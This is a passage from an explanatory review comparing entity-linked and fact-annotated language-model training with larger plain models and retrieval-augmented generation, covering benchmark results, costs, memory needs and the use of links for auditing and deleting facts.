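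The format is also a practical limitation, because every question and document has to go through the name tagger and another program must restore the names in the answer. With real names, a KLLM's score on FEVER, a test of checking claims against evidence, fell from 93.8 to 89.6. That was still higher than the score of any plain model in the main comparison, but the researchers don't report a test with real names for Natural Questions. They also fine-tuned the models separately on each benchmark's training questions, so the results don't show how a KLLM would perform as a general assistant. The largest training run used 20 billion tokens, and Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the effect would last with trillions.

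Because the method has no coreference resolution, "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" generally get different placeholders. If a question uses one name and the retrieved passage uses the other, the placeholders don't show that they are the same person. An entity linker could give both names the same placeholder, so links might help even a model that is meant to store no facts about Obama.

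## Do larger models and document search make the links unnecessary?

Most of the models trained on linked or annotated text have been small, and the plain models they beat usually had no way to search. The leading models of 2026 are far larger. They were trained mostly on text without entity links, yet they can usually identify from context whether "Buffalo" means a city or a football team. For facts they didn't learn in training, they can search the web and retrieve a page that states them. A company that used a million chip-hours to link its training corpus might therefore gain only an ability that its next model would have had anyway.

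Some results from small models support this objection. T5 had no links, but it beat Entities as Experts on TriviaQA after it was trained to fill in missing names and dates. QueryLM, which was trained to use ordinary web search, did better than both LMLM and Co-LMLM when it could search the live web. The strength of the objection depends on how well general models recognise entities, how many facts they remember, and how document search compares with the lookups that models learn from annotated text.

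### Linking names without special training

*Evaluation of LLMs on Long-tail Entity Linking in Historical Documents* (Boscariol, Bulla and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3 on 928 sentences from nineteenth-century music periodicals. Each model received a sentence and one worked example, and had to list the entities in the sentence with their Wikipedia article titles. The paper compared these models, which had no special training in entity linking, with ReLiK, a dedicated entity linker.

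| System | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 60.3 | 47.3 | 53.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.8 | 48.6 | 53.2 |
| ReLiK | 45.7 | 72.8 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 40.1 | 34.9 | 37.3 |

GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama found more of the entities than ReLiK did, but more of their links were wrong. The scoring was strict, since a title with one wrong character counted as an error. But the researchers made the test easier by leaving out mentions that have no entry in Wikidata, so it doesn't measure whether a model can tell when there is nothing to link to.

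The models did well when the sentence contained clues. Both GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama recognised "Rossint", a scanning error, as the composer Rossini in a passage that names *The Barber of Seville*. No system recognised "Mr. Mocre" as Thomas Moore in a sentence with few other clues. The models made mistakes on obscure entities even with clues. Both linked "Teatro Santo Augustino in Genoa" to the Teatro Carlo Felice, a more famous theatre in the same city. For entities with at most 20 triples in Wikidata, the general models found fewer than 30%, and ReLiK found about 15%.

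When Boscariol and colleagues asked for QIDs instead of titles in a preliminary experiment, GPT-3.5 made up plausible numbers and its precision fell below 1%. Q40435 can't be worked out from the name "Buffalo", and a model can identify the right city in a text without having memorised its number. A program can easily fix this by looking up the QID from the title or giving the model a list of candidates.

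GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. In 2026, Polat and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, which correctly linked most obscure entities with famous namesakes. Its task was easier, because the mentions were already marked and it chose from a list of candidates. But it is a small model, and a leading one would presumably do better.

So general models seem able to resolve most names, and they will probably get better at it. But the same models can also add links, which makes the links cheaper and more accurate. And a model that interprets "Buffalo" correctly during training leaves no record of it, so anyone who needs that record still has to use a program to create it.

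### Facts from memory

Larger models trained on more text can evidently remember many obscure facts without a database. When Haas and colleagues released SimpleQA Verified, a test for models without tools, in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led, ahead of the newer GPT-5. That December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported accuracy of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Feldman and colleagues' plain model, which has 360 million weights and was trained on web pages, scored 1.3%.

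Scores on this test also depend on how readily a model guesses. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that runs SimpleQA Verified itself, found that without further instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 64% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. A model that declines 64% can't get more than 36% right, even if it could answer every question correctly. This limit probably explains much of Co-LMLM's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has told models that there is no penalty for a wrong guess. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

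A test that penalises wrong guesses is more useful for judging reliability. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. If $c$ is the share of right answers and $w$ the share of wrong ones, the test's net score amounts to

$$S = 100\,(c - w)$$

Declining to answer costs nothing. The test also has a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right:

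$$h = \frac{w}{1 - c}$$

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. On 1 November 2026, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 54. The improvement is larger than the difference between these scores, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

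The leading models get their scores in different ways. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with a net score of 54 and had a hallucination rate of 11%. The two formulas imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and declined or only partly answered the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score was 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Someone who can't check the answers may prefer Gemini 4 Carbon because it gives fewer wrong answers, even though its accuracy is lower.

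Even the most accurate model failed to answer about a third of these questions correctly. It isn't clear that entity links would help, because the questions come from academic and industry sources, and many professional facts, such as how a programming library behaves, are unlikely to be in Wikidata.

The Parametric part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) is a better test of what links might add. Its questions cover topics that many users ask about, and Wikipedia supports every answer, so the models were very likely trained on the relevant text. It includes only questions that were difficult for models. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on this part, and 55% fewer on the part where models can search.

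When a model gets a Wikipedia fact wrong, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that recall is the bottleneck. Its test, WikiProfile, gives a model the original context of a fact to test whether the model has stored it. Other questions ask for the same fact with less context, in different words or in the opposite direction. If the argument is right, links that help a large model store more facts would address the smaller part of the problem. Document search avoids both storage and recall failures because the model can read the answer.

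### Passages against lookups

The usual way to add search is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds documents relevant to each question and puts them in the model's input. RAG needs no annotated training text. In the 2025 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues compared RAG with an LMLM. They used BM25, a keyword search, to find four 100-word Wikipedia passages for each prompt, and did not train the model to use them. All the models in the table have about 355 million weights.

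| Model | FActScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 | 15.2 | 28.4 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 with RAG | 20.1 | 75.8 |
| Plain model trained on the LMLM's Wikipedia text | 14.4 | 44.9 |
| LMLM | 23.9 | 58.7 |

The first row of the paper's three-row comparison gives the scores of OpenAI's GPT-2, and the appendix confirms that the researchers used GPT-2 for RAG. The paper labels this row "Standard", its usual name for a plain model trained on the same text as the LMLM, but that model is in the third row.

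This label exaggerates the LMLM's gain over a plain model on T-REx, where the matched plain model scored 44.9, not 28.4. It doesn't change which method scored higher. The two plain models were about equal on FActScore, so the choice between them probably mattered little there. On T-REx, RAG won by 17 points even though it started from the weaker model.

The two tests suit different methods. T-REx statements come from Wikipedia, and Zhao and colleagues point out that the search may return the missing words verbatim. A biography contains dozens of facts, and four passages retrieved using the person's name may not cover them, whereas the LMLM can look up each fact separately. The researchers also found that irrelevant text in the passages distracted small models. They expect larger models that can follow instructions to do better with RAG.

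Feldman and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison between Co-LMLM and a plain model trained on the same web pages. They used the same kind of keyword search on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and also added the retrieved passages to Co-LMLM's input.

| Model, 360 million weights | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Plain model with RAG | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
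| SmolLM2 with RAG | 52.2 | 36.9 | 17.9 | 86.7 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with a forced lookup | 43.3 | 53.3 | 27.6 | 59.3 |
| Co-LMLM with RAG | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

RAG did better than Co-LMLM's ordinary lookups on TriviaQA and T-REx, but worse on PopQA and SimpleQA Verified, which have more questions about obscure subjects. On PopQA, Co-LMLM led by nearly 17 points. Even with RAG, SmolLM2 scored well below Co-LMLM there, although it was trained on over 40 times as much text.

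Feldman and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other. That is clearly true on TriviaQA and T-REx. On the other two tests, forcing Co-LMLM to make a lookup before answering worked about as well as adding the passages, so the passages may have helped there mostly by making up for lookups the model failed to make.

The RAG in both comparisons is also much simpler than the search that leading models use. It runs a single keyword search on the user's own words, while a current model can reword its query, open several pages and search again. Feldman and colleagues leave larger models to future work, so their results don't show whether lookups would add anything to a leading model that can search well.

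### Tokens, time and memory

Annotation happens only once, but it has to cover every document, including the many that nobody will ever ask about. Co-LMLM also has to process the whole corpus to build its database, and this has to be repeated for a different model. A keyword index of plain text needs neither step and works with any model.

Lookups are cheaper once the model is in use. Suppose a response has $C$ ordinary tokens and $K$ lookups, and each lookup returns $L_a$ tokens on average. With Co-LMLM, the total length is

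$$C + K(L_a + 2)$$

because each lookup also needs an opening and a closing marker. Feldman and colleagues compared this with a version that writes each query as a question of $L_q$ tokens, for which the total is $C + K(L_q + L_a + 3)$. The questions had about 13 tokens. For ten lookups that each return four tokens, Co-LMLM adds 60 tokens and the question-writing version adds 200. The RAG set-up adds 400 words of passages, or roughly 500 tokens, to every prompt, even if the model already knows the answer.

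Using fewer tokens doesn't necessarily make a response faster. A model can process all the RAG passages together before it starts generating text, while each lookup interrupts generation. Co-LMLM takes 2.2 milliseconds to form a query, not including the database search. The speed of that search depends mostly on whether the index is in GPU memory or ordinary memory.

The database can take far more memory than the model. Each of Co-LMLM's vectors has 960 numbers, which the researchers compressed to 240 short codes. At one byte per code, the usual size, the 240 million facts from Wikipedia need about 58 gigabytes, not counting the text of the facts. For the database of 2.2 billion facts, they reduced each vector to 96 codes, which still need about 211 gigabytes in total. The model's weights take about 0.7 gigabytes at two bytes each. A data centre can easily provide enough memory for the database,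 but a phone, where a very small model would be most useful, can't. Feldman and colleagues did not closely examine how many wrong lookups the compression causes.

### Memories without names

Some recent models have a large memory but no links, documents or readable facts. They add memory layers or tables of learned vectors to a network and use only a few entries at a time, so the model can hold more information without using all of its weights for every token. Feldman and colleagues cite several such methods, including *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), and say that they can improve perplexity or factual accuracy, but that people can't directly inspect or edit what the memory holds.

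Entities as Experts also kept learned vectors in a memory, but it used Wikipedia's hyperlinks to tie each vector to an entity, such as Darwin, so a person could at least tell which entity's vector the model had used. The newer methods may be just as accurate without links, but they don't give an auditor an entity name to look for.

Even a named vector is of limited use for checking facts. An auditor who finds the entry for Napoleon in an LMLM's database can read his date of birth, "August 15, 1769", and compare it with another source. A vector for Napoleon is a list of numbers, and the date may be spread over many of them or stored elsewhere in the network.

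### Answers and records

For someone who mainly wants correct answers from a large model with web access, the links are largely unnecessary. The experiments with linked and annotated text used much smaller models, and some of the gains shrank when the plain model had more text to learn from. Search can also find facts that no graph contains. The case for annotated text is stronger when a small model has to answer questions about rare entities, provided there is enough memory for the database. But Co-LMLM got its results without QIDs, so they are better evidence for marking facts than for linking entities.

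Search helps much less with deleting a fact. Removing a page from the collection that a RAG system searches does not change the model's weights, which may hold the same fact from training. Correcting the page may also fail, because a model may answer from what it learned in training instead of from the page, as LMEnt's models sometimes did when a prompt contradicted what they had learned. A large model with good instructions would probably follow its sources more often, but that is not enough for someone who has promised to delete personal data.

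Search also can't replace links for studying or cleaning a corpus. A search engine returns the few pages that best fit a question, but counting how often a corpus states Marie Curie's birthplace, or removing every false statement about it, requires finding all the relevant passages, including those that call her "she". A large language model could read the whole corpus and decide which passages are about Curie, but this would be another method of entity linking, and it would currently take a great deal of computation. The links can also stay in a separate index, as in LMEnt, so they don't have to be part of the text a model reads.
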